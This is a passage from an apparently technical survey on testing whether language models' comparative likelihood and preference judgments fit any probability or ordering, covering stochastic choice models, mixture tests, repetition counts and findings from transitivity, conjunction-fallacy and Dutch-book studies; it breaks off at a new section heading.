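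### Three models of variable answers

Even without position bias, a language model's answers may vary. A stochastic model of choice specifies which patterns of variation are compatible with an underlying order. The *choice rate* q(A, B) is the share of sessions in which the language model picks A over B, averaged over both presentation orders. It is not the probability of either event. The three stochastic models below assume the language model always picks one of the two events. A tester who also allows EQUAL and NONE can exclude those answers and apply the stochastic models to the rest, but should report how many were excluded.

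Psychologists developed these models to test whether choices are transitive. Each has a counterpart for judgments of likelihood, which replaces transitive orders with orders that some probability can represent.

| Model | For transitive orders | For representable orders |
|---|---|---|
| Weak stochastic transitivity | If q(a, b) and q(b, c) are at least ½, so is q(a, c) | One probability measure fits all the majority judgments |
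| Fixed order with error | There is one order, and the higher item wins at a rate of at least λ | There is one measure, and the likelier event wins at a rate of at least λ |
| Mixture | Each answer follows an order drawn at random | Each answer follows a measure drawn at random |

The threshold λ in the second model limits how often errors may occur. *Do large language models rank moral values?* (Wasson, Song and colleagues, 2026) tests it at ½ and at 9/10. At ½ it amounts to weak stochastic transitivity. Requiring 9/10 for every pair is too strict for a test with near-ties, because a coherent language model's answers to them may well vary between trials. The tester can instead keep only the pairs that reach the threshold and record the others as missing, much as the coding rule in the five-atom protocol does.

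In the mixture model, q(A, B) is the total weight of the orders that place A above B. No representable order contains all *m* distinct judgments in a certificate, so each order the model draws contains at most *m* − 1 of them. The choice rates for those *m* judgments therefore add up to at most *m* − 1.

For a cycle of three, the limit is q(a, b) + q(b, c) + q(c, a) ≤ 2. *Benchmarking the Rationality of AI Decision Making Using the Transitivity Axiom* (Song, Jennings and Davis-Stober, 2025) notes that the transitive mixture model requires only limits of this form with up to five items. Quasi-additivity is stricter. The rate for "dry" over "rain" and the rate for "rain or snow" over "dry or snow" can add up to at most 1, and the same holds with both judgments reversed. The language model must therefore pick "dry" over "rain" exactly as often as it picks "dry or snow" over "rain or snow". In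 the five-atom counterexample, the four critical rates can add up to at most 3, and they must add up to at least 1 because no measure fits the pattern with all four judgments reversed.

A full test of the mixture model needs another linear program to check whether any weights on the possible orders reproduce every choice rate. Wasson and colleagues solved such a program for the 5,040 possible orders of seven items. Five atoms have 516 × 120 = 61,920 representable rankings without ties, which is still manageable. Six atoms have about 89 million, so the test would need a method that doesn't list them all.

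### When majority answers mislead

Majority answers can be incoherent even when every single answer follows a coherent order. Suppose a model draws one of these orders in each session, with equal probability:

- *a* over *b* over *c*
- *b* over *c* over *a*
- *c* over *a* over *b*

Suppose a model ranks *a* > *b* > *c* in one session, *b* > *c* > *a* in another, and *c* > *a* > *b* in a third. It then picks *a* over *b*, *b* over *c*, and *c* over *a* in two sessions out of three each. The majority judgments form a cycle, although the model never used a cyclic order. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* traces this observation to Ramon Llull's thirteenth-century writings on church elections. The Marquis de Condorcet later formalized it as the voting paradox.

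The five-atom violation can arise in the same way. Reversing any one of the four critical judgments makes the ranking representable, so four coherent rankings each contain three of them. If a model draws these four rankings equally often, it gives each critical judgment in 75% of sessions. All four majority judgments then match the counterexample, and no probability fits them. More repetitions would only confirm these majorities. The four rates add up to 3, the most that a mixture of coherent rankings allows.

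Choice rates can also be inconsistent with every mixture of orders when the majorities contain no cycle. Wasson and colleagues give the example of a chooser who always picks *x* over *y* and *y* over *z*, but picks *x* over *z* only half the time. Every order that places *x* above *y* and *y* above *z* must also place *x* above *z*, so any mixture of these orders would require the chooser to pick *x* over *z* every time.

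If a language model's answers come from a single probability measure with occasional errors, the majority answers should fit that measure. If the majorities fit no single probability measure but the mixture model passes, the answers could come from several measures, each used some of the time.

The mixture model for transitive orders also fits coin-toss answers perfectly, because giving all orders equal weight produces a choice rate of ½ for every pair. The mixture model for representable orders can reject such answers if the test covers enough pairs. No probability measure makes more than one of "dry", "rain" and "snow" likelier than its complement, so the choice rates for those three judgments can add up to at most 1, while coin tossing gives 1.5. Coin tossing still passes on the four critical pairs alone, so a pass there is more informative when the choice rates are well away from ½.

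### From counts to evidence

Twelve choices out of 20 do not establish a choice rate above ½, since a fair coin gives 12 or more heads in 20 tosses about a quarter of the time. Counting contradictions in the raw majorities ignores this uncertainty. Qian and colleagues, for example, report a cycle rate, the share of all triples of items that form a cycle. A model that follows a perfect order with 5% random error produces cycles in about 4.8% of triples, and one that answers at random does so in 25%. A rate of 4% could therefore come entirely from random error. In a 2015 commentary, Brown, Davis-Stober and Regenwetter objected to a similar index in *Neural signatures of intransitive preferences*, a study of people's brains, because the index was not based on a model of choice. They reclassified the participants using the mixture model and weak stochastic transitivity.

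An order-constrained test accounts for the uncertainty. It finds the choice rates that fit the data most closely while obeying the model's restrictions, then calculates how often those rates would produce data at least as far from them as the observed data. If this would happen very rarely, the tester rejects the model.

A Bayes factor divides the probability of the data under the restricted model by their probability under a model that allows any choice rates. Each probability is an average over the rates that the model permits. Song and colleagues count a value above 3.16 as substantial evidence for transitivity, a value below 0.316 as substantial evidence against it, and anything in between as inconclusive.

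A test of the four critical pairs alone can never give substantial evidence of coherence on this scale. If all choice rates are equally plausible at the outset, the 16 possible patterns of majority choices are equally likely, and 14 of them are representable. The Bayes factor in favour of representability therefore cannot exceed 16/14, or about 1.14. Evidence against representability can be much stronger. If the model makes the counterexample's choice in 12 of 20 sessions for each pair, the Bayes factor is about 0.65, which is inconclusive. With 60 of 100 sessions for each pair, it falls to about 0.10. A test of all 90 pairs can produce a very large Bayes factor in favour of representability, but nearly all of it will come from the model's obeying de Finetti's axioms.

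### What studies of transitivity have found

Researchers have applied these methods to language models' preferences and moral rankings. None of the studies below asked models which of two events was more likely, and none tested additivity.

For a 2025 benchmark, Song and colleagues asked ten versions of Meta's Llama 2 and Llama 3 to choose between pairs of gambles, such as a 7/24 chance of $5.00 or an 8/24 chance of $4.75. The gambles came from five sets of five, which psychologists had designed to produce cycles in people's choices. They presented every pair in both orders, in six formats and with ten random seeds, for 60,000 choices in total. Of the 600 Bayes factors they calculated, only 11 gave substantial evidence against transitivity, ten against the mixture model and one against weak stochastic transitivity. All 11 came from versions tuned for chat or for following instructions, and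 seven of those came from Llama 3 8B Instruct.

Their follow-up, *Benchmarking Large Language Model Rationality Using Measurement Axioms* (Song, Jennings and Davis-Stober, 2026), used the same gambles with 20 open models, but read the choice rates directly from the token probabilities of the answers. The results were less favourable, with about a quarter of the choice sets violating weak stochastic transitivity at the default temperature. Differences in scoring probably explain part of the gap between the studies. The first had only 20 choices per pair and did not count inconclusive results as failures, while the second counted a choice set as a failure if any of its ten triples broke the rule, however slightly.

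Token probabilities involve no sampling, so the cycles in the follow-up were not chance fluctuations. Two thirds of them (222 of 330) followed a pattern known from people, who tend to choose the bigger prize when the chances are close and the better chance when they are not. Two further results matter for the design of a likelihood test:

- Raising the temperature made more choice sets fit the mixture model, from an average of 25.2 out of 30 to 28.1. The researchers attribute this to choice rates moving towards ½, not to more coherent preferences.
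- Showing a model its ten previous choices halved the number of sets that satisfied weak stochastic transitivity, from an average of 22.7 out of 30 to 11.1, in the 12 models tested. Earlier answers in a conversation can evidently make later ones less consistent.

Wasson and colleagues' November 2026 study of moral rankings used five more recent models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, with reasoning turned off. The models read two short descriptions of wrongdoing and chose the worse act. Each act violated one of seven moral principles, such as fairness, loyalty or physical care, which makes 21 pairs of principles. Six levels of severity, two presentation orders and five models gave 60 choice sets.

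| Test | Choice sets that passed |
|---|---|
| One order, followed at least half the time | 36 of 60 (60%) |
| One order, followed at least 90% of the time | 8 of 60 (13%) |
| Mixture of orders | 13 of 60 (22%) |

The result for mixtures may be less bad than it looks. With exact choice rates, even a tiny discrepancy can count as a failure. For example, a model that picks *x* over *y* and *y* over *z* 99% of the time, and *x* over *z* 97% of the time, almost always follows a single order. It still violates the mixture model, because 0.99 + 0.99 − 0.97 is 1.01, and the mixture model allows at most 1.

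The effect of presentation order is harder to dismiss. Swapping the two descriptions changed the ranking or the set of violations in 26 of 30 cases. In one case, Grok ranked harm to physical care as the worst violation in one order and the second least serious in the other.

Averaging hid this instability. When the researchers averaged each model's 12 choice sets, four of the five models satisfied both weak stochastic transitivity and the mixture model. For three of those four, the resulting ranking matched none of those from the individual sets. This is partly because averaging choice rates that fit the mixture model always produces rates that fit it, and averaging rates that do not fit may do so too. The same is true of mixtures of representable orders. A tester should therefore examine each presentation order and each wording separately before relying on an average.

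*Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (September 2026) tested whether any single ranking with random noise could explain a model's choices. Seven open models compared 50 items in each of four tasks: which joke is funnier, whom a runaway car should hit, which city has more people and which isotope has the longer half-life. The test was *strong stochastic transitivity*, which requires q(a, c) to be at least as large as both q(a, b) and q(b, c) when those two rates are at least ½. Any statistical model that gives each item one score and adds independent noise must satisfy this condition.

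The researchers fitted the closest model of this kind without assuming a particular shape for the noise. They then simulated 1,000 sets of answers from it and compared the violations with those in the real data. The real violations were larger than noise could explain in nearly every combination of language model and task, and they persisted when the researchers held the wording and presentation order constant.

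As an alternative to a single ranking, the study fitted mixtures of up to five, each with its own Bradley–Terry scores. These mixtures usually predicted unseen comparisons at least as well. On city populations, DeepSeek-R1 14B seemed to place Denver third in two of its rankings and 41st in the main one. But in eight of the 28 combinations, the fitted mixture was essentially one ranking, even though the noise test had found violations there too. Rejecting simple noise therefore does not by itself show that a model switches between coherent rankings.

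The noise test would be even riskier for judgments about events. It assumes that the noise in different comparisons is unrelated, but events that share atoms also share noise. The study lists correlated noise as a limitation. Suppose a model's probabilities for rain, snow, hail and dry weather shift a little from session to session. It might pick "rain or snow" over "rain or hail" 95% of the time, because any shift in rain affects both sides equally. It might pick "rain or hail" over "dry" only 55% of the time and "rain or snow" over "dry" 57%, because shifts in rain don't cancel in those comparisons. These rates violate strong stochastic transitivity even though every answer comes from a coherent probability. The mixture of representable orders allows for this, so it is the better test for likelihood.

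### How many repetitions a five-atom test needs

The number of repetitions depends mainly on how close the choice rates are to ½. Take the critical pair {2, 4} and {1, 5}, and suppose that the model picks {2, 4} in 60% of sessions. The tester wants to show that the rate is above ½, with at most a 5% chance of a false alarm and an 80% chance of success if the rate really is 60%. For a true rate *q*, the number of sessions is roughly

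[(1.645 × 0.5 + 0.842 × √(q(1 − q))) / (q − 0.5)]².

The constants 1.645 and 0.842 come from the normal distribution and correspond to a one-sided 5% false-positive rate and 80% power. For *q* = 0.6, the formula gives about 150 sessions, half in each presentation order.

Proving the five-atom violation is harder because the tester has to establish all four critical majorities. The tester doesn't need to correct for testing four pairs, since a false alarm would require every pair to pass, including one whose majority is not real. But if four independent tests each succeed 80% of the time, all four succeed together only 41% of the time. For all four to succeed together 80% of the time, each must succeed about 95% of the time.

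| Choice rate | Sessions to establish one majority | Sessions per pair to establish all four |
|---|---|---|
| 55% | 620 | 1,050 |
| 60% | 150 | 260 |
| 70% | 40 | 60 |
| 80% | 15 | 25 |

Studies of people rarely collect enough choices to reach the upper rows of the table. *Individuals with ventromedial frontal damage display unstable but transitive preferences*, for instance, collected 15 choices per pair. With a language model, it is feasible to run 260 sessions for each of four pairs. If the token probabilities of the answers are usable, one call for each order of the options is enough.

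The specimen protocol is suitable only for a first pass. A model that favours one event 60% of the time in each order would meet the protocol's eight-out-of-ten standard in both orders less than 3% of the time. Even if the rate were 90%, the protocol would record all four critical judgments in only 56% of tests. Failing to find a violation of C₄ is therefore only weak evidence that there isn't one.

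A two-stage design needs fewer sessions than repeating every comparison many times. The first stage asks about all 90 disjoint pairs 20 times each, which takes 1,800 sessions and settles the clear comparisons. If the near-ties lean towards a certificate, the second stage repeats only the judgments in that certificate. Four pairs at 260 sessions each would add 1,040 sessions. The second stage must use only new answers, because searching 90 noisy judgments for a contradiction tends to pick out errors that happen to form one.

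Ruling out a mixture of coherent rankings is a separate task that requires the four critical rates to add up to more than 3, an average above 75%. If each rate is 80%, about 110 sessions per pair are enough to show this with the same error limits. If each is 60%, they add up to only 2.4, and no number of repetitions of these four questions can rule out a mixture.

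## What tests of language models have found

No published study appears to have checked a language model's comparisons of likelihood against C₄ or any higher cancellation condition, and no one appears to have tested quasi-additivity by asking for comparisons. Andrews comes closest to proposing such a test, with exhaustive checks for stated probabilities, for purchases on a budget, and for portfolios of assets that each pay out in one state of the world. Portfolios can reveal comparisons because someone who puts more money on rain than on snow at equal prices presumably thinks rain is more likely. In August 2026, Andrews wrote that tests of this kind on language models "appear not to exist".

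The direct evidence on likelihood therefore covers only one condition, that a part cannot be likelier than the whole. The transitivity studies in the last section also used comparisons, but not of how likely two events were. The rest of the evidence comes from numerical estimates, which can break the axioms of probability and still put the events in the same order as a probability would.

### Comparing a part with the whole

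The best-known test of this condition is the Linda problem, which Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman made famous in the 1980s. The respondent reads about Linda, an outspoken philosophy graduate who cares about social justice, and judges whether she is more likely to be a bank teller or a bank teller who is active in the feminist movement. Every feminist bank teller is a bank teller, so the second option can't be more probable. Choosing it is called the conjunction fallacy, and that single judgment is enough to prove that no probability fits the respondent's judgments.

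Imperatrice, Kameneva and colleagues (2026), in *Are AI Decision Models Biased?*, put two questions of this type to Jev, a model from TypeSafe. Jev takes text as input, but its output is only a choice from a list of options and a probability for each option. Each question asked whether a person was more likely to have a certain occupation or to have that occupation and belong to an activist group. One question used the original wording from psychology, and the other used an adapted version. Jev answered each question 500 times, with the options in reverse order half the time.

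The model chose correctly all 500 times on the original and incorrectly all 500 times on the adapted version. Swapping the options never changed its choice. In the adapted version, it gave the correct option a probability of less than 3%, so the options were not close enough for random error to explain the wrong choices.

Imperatrice and colleagues collected 15,000 more responses on 30 conjunction tasks. Jev broke the conjunction rule in 54% of the responses, slightly above the 50% expected from a coin toss. Its accuracy varied widely with the wording and the order of the options.

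Part of this failure may come from the format. The probabilities that Jev returns for its options add up to 1, which suits options that exclude one another. Here the options overlap, since one is an occupation and the other is the same occupation plus activism. A model that treats all options as exclusive might read "bank teller" as "bank teller but not an activist", which can make the longer option likelier. A tester could check this by adding "whether or not she is an activist" to the shorter option. However, the format doesn't explain why Jev gave 500 correct answers to the original question, which was presented in the same way. Familiarity with a famous puzzle seems a more natural reason for that difference.

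Chat models may recognise the puzzle too. Suri and colleagues found conjunction errors in GPT-3.5 in 2024, but a correct answer to the standard wording is weak evidence of reasoning if the model has read it many times. *Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks* (2025) includes a version that separates recall from reasoning. The description states that Linda is active in the feminist movement, and the options are "bank teller" and "active in the feminist movement". The second is certain, so a model that repeats the famous answer, "bank teller", gets it wrong.

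The nested questions in the temperature protocol avoid both difficulties. They have no famous answer for a model to recall, and a list containing only "74 to 79" is hard to misread when the other list contains both "74 to 79" and "80 to 85".

### The same condition in numbers

Freedman and Toni (2025), in *Exploring the Potential for Large Language Models to Demonstrate Rational Probabilistic Beliefs*, asked seven models for numbers instead of comparisons. They used 400 claims of uncertain truth (100 for GPT-4o, to save money), such as the claim that left-handed people have a slightly higher average IQ than right-handed people. Each claim came with a narrower version, a broader version and a negation, and the models rated every statement separately. The table shows GPT-4o's results under four ways of getting a number.

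| How GPT-4o gave its number | Narrower claim rated lower | Broader claim rated higher | Claim and negation more than 10 points from 100% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated directly | 66% | 74% | 59% |
| Stated after step-by-step reasoning | 66% | 79% | 56% |
| Calculated from arguments for and against | 62% | 82% | 61% |
| Averaged over the likeliest number tokens | 76% | 83% | 58% |

The first two columns make the models look less coherent than they were, because Freedman and Toni counted ties as failures. They argue that the extra possibility in a broader claim always has some chance of being true. If so, a tie is inaccurate but still coherent, since a probability measure can assign that possibility zero. Ties are also common when a model gives round numbers. Averaging over tokens produces finer numbers, which may be why it did best on both part-whole checks but barely changed the results of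 the negation check.

Matta, Naphade and Zou (2026), in *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models*, used two-step questions like "Where was the director of *Jaws* born?" Anyone who answers this correctly can also answer "Where was Steven Spielberg born?", so confidence in the full question should not exceed confidence in the second step. They asked a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model each question 16 times and measured confidence as the share of answers that agreed. In 31% of cases, confidence was higher for the full question than for the second step.

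This result measures how consistently the model repeats an answer, not its comparative judgments or stated probabilities. Matta and colleagues therefore point out that a violation could mean either that the model's beliefs are incoherent or that the frequency of an answer doesn't measure belief. Chance variation in the sampled answers is a third possible explanation. If the model's true rates of agreement were 70% on the full question and 80% on the second step, which is coherent, 16 answers to each would still show a higher rate for the full question about 19% of the time. Matta and colleagues describe many of the drops in confidence as substantial, so chance probably doesn't explain them all, but the 31% is not an error rate for the model's judgments.

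When the model rated its own answers, violations fell to 4.9%. This was not an improvement, because the model rated almost everything close to 100%, and two ratings of 100% can't be in the wrong order.

He, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *IDEA*, report a result that has little to do with the axioms, although it resembles a test of order. Their system lists factors favouring an outcome, such as a bank approving a loan, and asks a model to rate that outcome on a seven-step scale from "very unlikely" to "very likely". In 87.6% of 7,680 pairs, a case with more favourable factors got at least as high a rating as the same case with fewer. The figure ranged from 80.8% to 94.2% and was higher for larger models.

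The model rated the cases one at a time, so these are not comparative judgments. More importantly, no case is part of another. An applicant with a steady job and savings is a different case from one with a steady job and no savings, and the axioms of probability don't determine which loan the bank is more likely to approve. A "violation" means that the model didn't treat a favourable factor as favourable. Many pairs will also tie on a seven-step scale, and He and colleagues count a tie as a success.

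### Sums that miss their total

Additivity has only numerical tests. In an early one, Zhu and Griffiths (2024), in *Incoherent Probability Judgments in Large Language Models*, took 24 pairs of events, such as rainy weather and cold weather on a random day in England. They asked GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and two sizes of Llama 2 for the probability of each event and of combinations such as "A or B". For any two events, this sum should be zero:

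P(A) + P(B and not A) − P(A or B)

The models' answers followed a pattern also seen in people. Sums with more plus signs than minus signs tended to come out above zero, by an amount that grew with the surplus of plus signs. Sums with equal numbers of each, such as P(A) + P(B) − P(A and B) − P(A or B), stayed close to zero. Larger models deviated less, but none was fully coherent.

Zhu and Griffiths explain the pattern with a theory of human judgment called the Bayesian Sampler. It assumes that the judge has a coherent probability *p* for each event but can't read it off. Instead, the judge draws N imaginary samples, counts how many contain the event, and pulls the result towards one half. If β is the strength of the pull, the average stated number is

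N/(N + 2β) × *p* + β/(N + 2β).

With eight samples and β = 1, this is 0.8*p* + 0.1. The 0.8*p* parts cancel in any correct identity, and each term adds or subtracts 0.1 according to its sign, so the sum above comes to 0.1. A rival theory, in which the judge miscounts some of the samples, predicts a similar pattern, and the models' answers did not distinguish between them.

More recent systems' judgments still fail to fit any probability, though by very different amounts. In *Beyond Calibration*, Li, He and Li (2026) gave Jev and the language model Qwen3.8-27B 160 items with exactly three possible labels. For some items, the systems had to judge whether one sentence entails another, contradicts it or does neither. For others, they had to judge whether a medical study answers its question with yes, no or neither. For each label, the researchers asked separately whether it applied, whether it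 did not apply, and whether one of the other two applied.

When Jev's numbers for a label and its negation were added, the sum differed from 1 by 0.064 on average, about five times what its random variation would produce. For Qwen, the average difference was 0.122 using its stated probabilities and 0.293 using the probabilities of its answer tokens "yes" and "no", so the same model can look more than twice as incoherent in one format as in another. In 196 of 480 pairs, the token probabilities favoured "no" for both a statement and its negation.

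Jev's numbers for the three labels added up to 1.14 on average. Support theory predicts a sum above 1. It also predicts a higher number for "either neutral or contradiction" than for "not entailment", but Li and colleagues found no such effect in Jev or Qwen. This slightly eases the concern that describing every union as a list would distort a test's results. *When "A or B" Is Less Likely than A* (2026) found a similar excess in models that answer questions about images. At every model size, an option that merged several others got less probability than those options had received in total when listed separately.

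The largest discrepancy comes from asking a model to rate answers it has just given. Matta and colleagues had Qwen answer each factual question 16 times and rate its confidence after each answer. The sum of the ratings for the different answers to a question differed from 1 by about 5 on average. The model was close to certain of several rival answers to the same question. Each rating came straight after the answer it rated, so the context favoured a different answer each time.

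Filbry and colleagues measured how much the context matters. They wrote sets of related forecasting questions, such as what rating a film will get on Rotten Tomatoes, and looked for Dutch books, sets of bets that guarantee a loss to anyone who accepts the stated odds. They used ten scenarios to test each of three rules: that probabilities add up to 1, that part of an event is no more likely than the whole, and that two descriptions of the same event have the same probability.

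When Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemma 4 and Qwen 2.5 answered in separate chats, almost every combination of model and rule allowed a Dutch book in more than half of the scenarios. When they answered within one conversation, the share fell to 10% for Gemini and to one of 30 scenarios for Gemma. Qwen, an older model, also improved. These shares don't reflect the size of a violation, so a difference of one percentage point between two descriptions counts as much as a difference of 50.

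Some models now pass the simplest check, that the probabilities of an event and its complement add up to 1, even when they give the two probabilities in separate sessions. Li and colleagues cite a comparison with human judges in which GPT-5 met this condition almost perfectly.

### Total probability

Harder tests combine several of a model's answers. Under the law of total probability, the chance of an event is its average chance across the possible circumstances, weighted by how likely each circumstance is. Potash (2026) tested this in *Latent Coherence* with short sets of records. One type of item describes several news sources' reports on a claim and each source's past accuracy. In separate sessions, the model estimates how likely the claim is to be true, how likely a source is to be careful, and how likely the claim would be if that source were careful and if it were careless. The first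 estimate should equal the value calculated from the others.

The gaps below are in log-odds, where 0.1 is about 2.5 percentage points when the probability is near 50%. Potash asked some items in three wordings to distinguish gaps that depended on the wording from gaps that persisted across wordings.

| Model | Average gap | Variation with wording | Persistent gap | 95% interval for persistent gap |
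|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 0.08 | 0.16 | 0.08 | 0.02 to 0.13 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.12 | 0.34 | 0.00 | 0.00 to 0.14 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 0.15 | 0.30 | 0.27 | 0.10 to 0.40 |
| Grok 4.7 | 0.21 | 0.51 | 0.21 | 0.00 to 0.32 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.26 | 0.50 | 0.28 | 0.10 to 0.40 |
| GLM 5.3 | 0.26 | 0.53 | 0.11 | 0.00 to 0.25 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 0.37 | 0.64 | 0.35 | 0.15 to 0.48 |

(The persistent gap gives extra weight to large errors, so it can exceed the average gap.)

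The two most coherent models were off by less than two percentage points on average. Gemini and GLM had the same average gap. GLM's gaps mostly scattered around zero as the wording changed, so averaging answers across wordings would shrink them. Gemini's varied just as much, but around values other than zero, so averaging would not remove them.

Average gaps were close to zero on the simpler items that stated every probability, where the model only had to calculate. Some errors remained even when every number was stated, and DeepSeek's persistent gap was larger on those items. Gaps were largest for claims made up of several linked sub-claims, reaching 0.64 for Gemini and 0.80 for Haiku when the records gave only verbal descriptions. Haiku's direct answers about these linked claims tended to be too high compared with its answers about the sub-claims, as in the conjunction fallacy, while Gemini's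 tended to be too low. More reasoning was not associated with more coherence. DeepSeek used almost 17,000 tokens of reasoning per answer and still had a persistent gap, while GPT-6.1 Sol used about 400.

Potash also had the correct probabilities, because the items came from specified rules. For every model, answers were less accurate on items with larger gaps. This is partly inevitable, since two answers that disagree can't both be right, but it makes the gap a useful warning of error when the correct probabilities are unknown.

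Wolf, Kleine Buening and colleagues (2026), in *Partition, Prompt, Aggregate*, apply the same law to groups of people. They split a population in two, then keep splitting each group in two to form a tree of smaller groups. Then they check whether the average of a model's estimates for the small groups, weighted by group size, matches its estimate for the whole population.

These tests involve multiplying probabilities, an operation with no counterpart in the cancellation conditions. But one consequence of the law can be tested with comparisons alone. Suppose a model ranks "the source is careful and the claim is true" above "the source is careful and the claim is false", and ranks the corresponding pair for a careless source the same way. To fit a probability, it must then rank "the claim is true" above "the claim is false". The opposite ranking would complete a certificate of three judgments.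 A tester could turn Potash's records into a comparative test by asking the model for these three rankings.

### Dutch books against fifteen models

Most of these studies check selected rules, but Andrews and Sarkar checked every consequence of the probability axioms for the 14 events they asked about. They chose 50 trading dates between August and December 2025 and two stocks on each date, for a total of 100 stock-days. In each session, they gave a model the stock's previous 60 daily returns, without the company's name, and asked for the probability of one event. They tested 15 models, including Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.5 Flash.

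Andrews and Sarkar measured incoherence by the guaranteed profit per unit staked. They proved that a profit of 0.02, for example, means the stated numbers can be made coherent by changing each by at most 0.02, and that no smaller limit would be enough.

The open-weight model GPT-OSS-120B did best, with an average profit of 0.0021. Its profit was at least 0.001 on 48 of the 100 stock-days and at least 0.01 on six. Rounding can't explain profits this large, because the models gave four decimal places and rounding to that precision produces a profit of at most 0.00005. Mistral Small 3.2 did worst, with an average of 0.199, nearly a hundred times as high. The best repair of its numbers would typically have to move at least one of them by about 20 percentage points.

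Accuracy varied far less than coherence. The models' Brier scores, which are the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if not), ranged only from 0.197 to 0.216. More coherent models tended to be more accurate, with a rank correlation of 0.91. However, coherence distinguished 101 of the 105 pairs of models with 95% confidence, while accuracy distinguished 32.

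The remaining experiments used GPT-OSS-120B alone. Its forecasts were less coherent when the questions had more logical links. In one comparison, Andrews and Sarkar kept the number of events at eight but chose them so that the probabilities of four joint events for two stocks had to add up to the probability of one of the single-stock events. This raised the average profit by 0.001, and a similar change for two days raised it by 0.002. Asking about a date two, five or ten years ahead produced profits of 0.007 to 0.008, more than three times the baseline.

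Changes to the prompt mattered too, and more information often made things worse.

| Change to the prompt | Effect on the guaranteed profit |
|---|---|
| Add how often past returns fell in each range | Lower |
| Tell the model to count those returns and adjust by judgment | Much higher |
| Name the company | Higher |
| Name the company and add a news headline | Much higher |
| Ask about an event and its complement together | Lower |
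| Ask about two events together when neither contains the other | Higher |
| Ask about all 14 events together | Almost zero |

In the last case, the remaining profit was about what rounding would produce. So the model could produce coherent numbers for these events, but didn't when given one event at a time.

Andrews and Sarkar added one of seven irrelevant notes from the person requesting the forecast. Most of the notes made the forecasts significantly less coherent, by a factor of about ten in the worst cases. The most harmful were a remark that the person knew little about forecasting but had a gut feeling of "around 70%", and a remark about feeling optimistic. Even mentioning that the person had drunk coffee that morning, or had a phone battery at 70%, made a measurable difference.

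### What incoherent numbers imply about the order

None of these profits shows that a model ranks events inconsistently. A model may have a coherent probability for every event but report a distorted number. If the same rule distorts every probability and always gives higher numbers to higher probabilities, the events stay in the same order even if the numbers no longer add up as probabilities should. The average answer in Zhu and Griffiths' theory follows such a rule. Here is one such rule, 0.8*p* + 0.1, applied to the Boston forecasts from the start.

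| Event | Coherent probability | Distorted number |
|---|---|---|
| dry or rain | 0.97 | 0.876 |
| dry or snow | 0.52 | 0.516 |
| rain or snow | 0.51 | 0.508 |
| dry | 0.49 | 0.492 |
| rain | 0.48 | 0.484 |
| snow | 0.03 | 0.124 |

The distorted numbers for dry, rain and snow rank the three outcomes in exactly the right order, but they add up to 1.1. A bettor could therefore guarantee a profit of 0.033, which is sixteen times the average guaranteed profit against GPT-OSS-120B.

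Some of the published failures could be harmless in this way. A remark about 70% that pulls every number towards 0.7 would create large Dutch books without reordering anything. Jev's averages also fit a harmless distortion. Li and colleagues' figures imply that it gave single labels an average probability of 0.38, where coherence requires 0.33, and their negations 0.67, which is almost exactly right. A rule that raises low probabilities and leaves higher ones alone could produce these averages while keeping the order, but averages can't show that Jev follows such a rule on each item.

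The order can change when the distortion depends on something other than the event's probability. Qwen's token probabilities were too low for the complement of a label, whether the question used "not" or listed the other two labels. Suppose a model's probabilities for three labels are 0.45, 0.35 and 0.20, and it reports the first correctly but gives "not the third" 0.40 instead of 0.80. The model then ranks the first label above an event that contains it, which is impossible under any probability.

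Whether a smaller discrepancy matters depends on which other events are in the test. In Andrews and Sarkar's example, the model gave the union of two ranges 0.8167, but its numbers for the two ranges add up to 0.7833. If replacing 0.8167 with 0.7833 makes all the numbers coherent, the replacement changes the ranking only if the model placed another event between those two values.

To see the harm, add a wheel with a red sector and a blue sector. The model gives red 0.41, blue 0.39 and "red or blue" 0.80. These numbers add up correctly, but the order now contains a contradiction:

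- red (0.41) over the first range (0.4000)
- blue (0.39) over the second range (0.3833)
- the union of the ranges (0.8167) over "red or blue" (0.80)

Each of the four events appears once on each side, alone or in a union, so the three judgments form a certificate. Without the wheel, the order would not have revealed the problem.

If the guaranteed profit is *t*, some coherent measure lies within *t* of every stated number. That measure must put two events in the same order as the stated numbers do if those numbers differ by more than 2*t*. At GPT-OSS-120B's average profit, this covers every pair more than 0.4 percentage points apart. At Mistral Small's, it covers only pairs more than 40 points apart, so the profit gives almost no information about that model's ranking.

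The five-atom violation can occur even when the profit is tiny. The events {1, 3} and {2, 4, 5} each have probability one half under the probabilities that tie the four critical pairs. A model might state 0.5001 for the first and 0.4999 for the second, and be off by 0.0001 in the same way on the other three pairs. The profit would be at most 0.0001, but no probability would fit the ranking.

In the Bayesian Sampler, a theory of noisy judgment, only the average answer keeps the order of the underlying probabilities. With eight samples and β = 1, single answers move in steps of 0.1, so if the underlying probabilities are 0.49 for dry and 0.48 for rain, the answers will often be tied or reversed. A ranking read from one set of stated numbers can therefore fail the test even if the underlying probabilities are coherent and the distortion keeps their order on average. Jev's numbers have only two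 decimal places, which creates more ties.

These results all use rankings inferred from numerical probabilities, and a model may rank events differently when asked to compare them directly. Researchers have tested Jev both ways. The probabilities it gave for a label and its negation added up to a total about six percentage points away from 100%, a much smaller error than Qwen's. But when it had to choose between a whole and one of its parts, it chose the part more than half the time. The contrast is suggestive at best, because the two studies used different material and the choice format may have skewed Jev's answers. Still, it shows why researchers need to test comparisons directly even when a model's numbers are fairly coherent.

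## Finding the cause of a failure

If a test finds no probability that fits a model's judgments, then the model has no single coherent ordering of the events, or its answers don't faithfully reflect how it orders them, or both. The test alone can't show which. Matta and colleagues make this point about confidence scores. If a way of measuring confidence passes separate checks of faithfulness and the scores still break the axioms, they attribute the incoherence to the model's beliefs.

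Their own results show how hard this is. The sampled scores that produced their 31% violation rate failed the check, because rewording a question changed the score by 0.163 on average. Chance explains part of that change. Even if a model had a 70% chance of giving a particular answer under both wordings, scores based on 16 answers each would differ by about 0.13 on average. But chance differences shrink with more answers, and when the researchers raised the number of answers from 4 to 16 in six other models, sensitivity to wording rose by 16%. Directly stated confidence changed by only 0.025, but it passed the check only because the model was almost always close to 100% confident. Passing is therefore little evidence that the method is faithful, since an unfaithful method would pass too.

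### Checks on the answers

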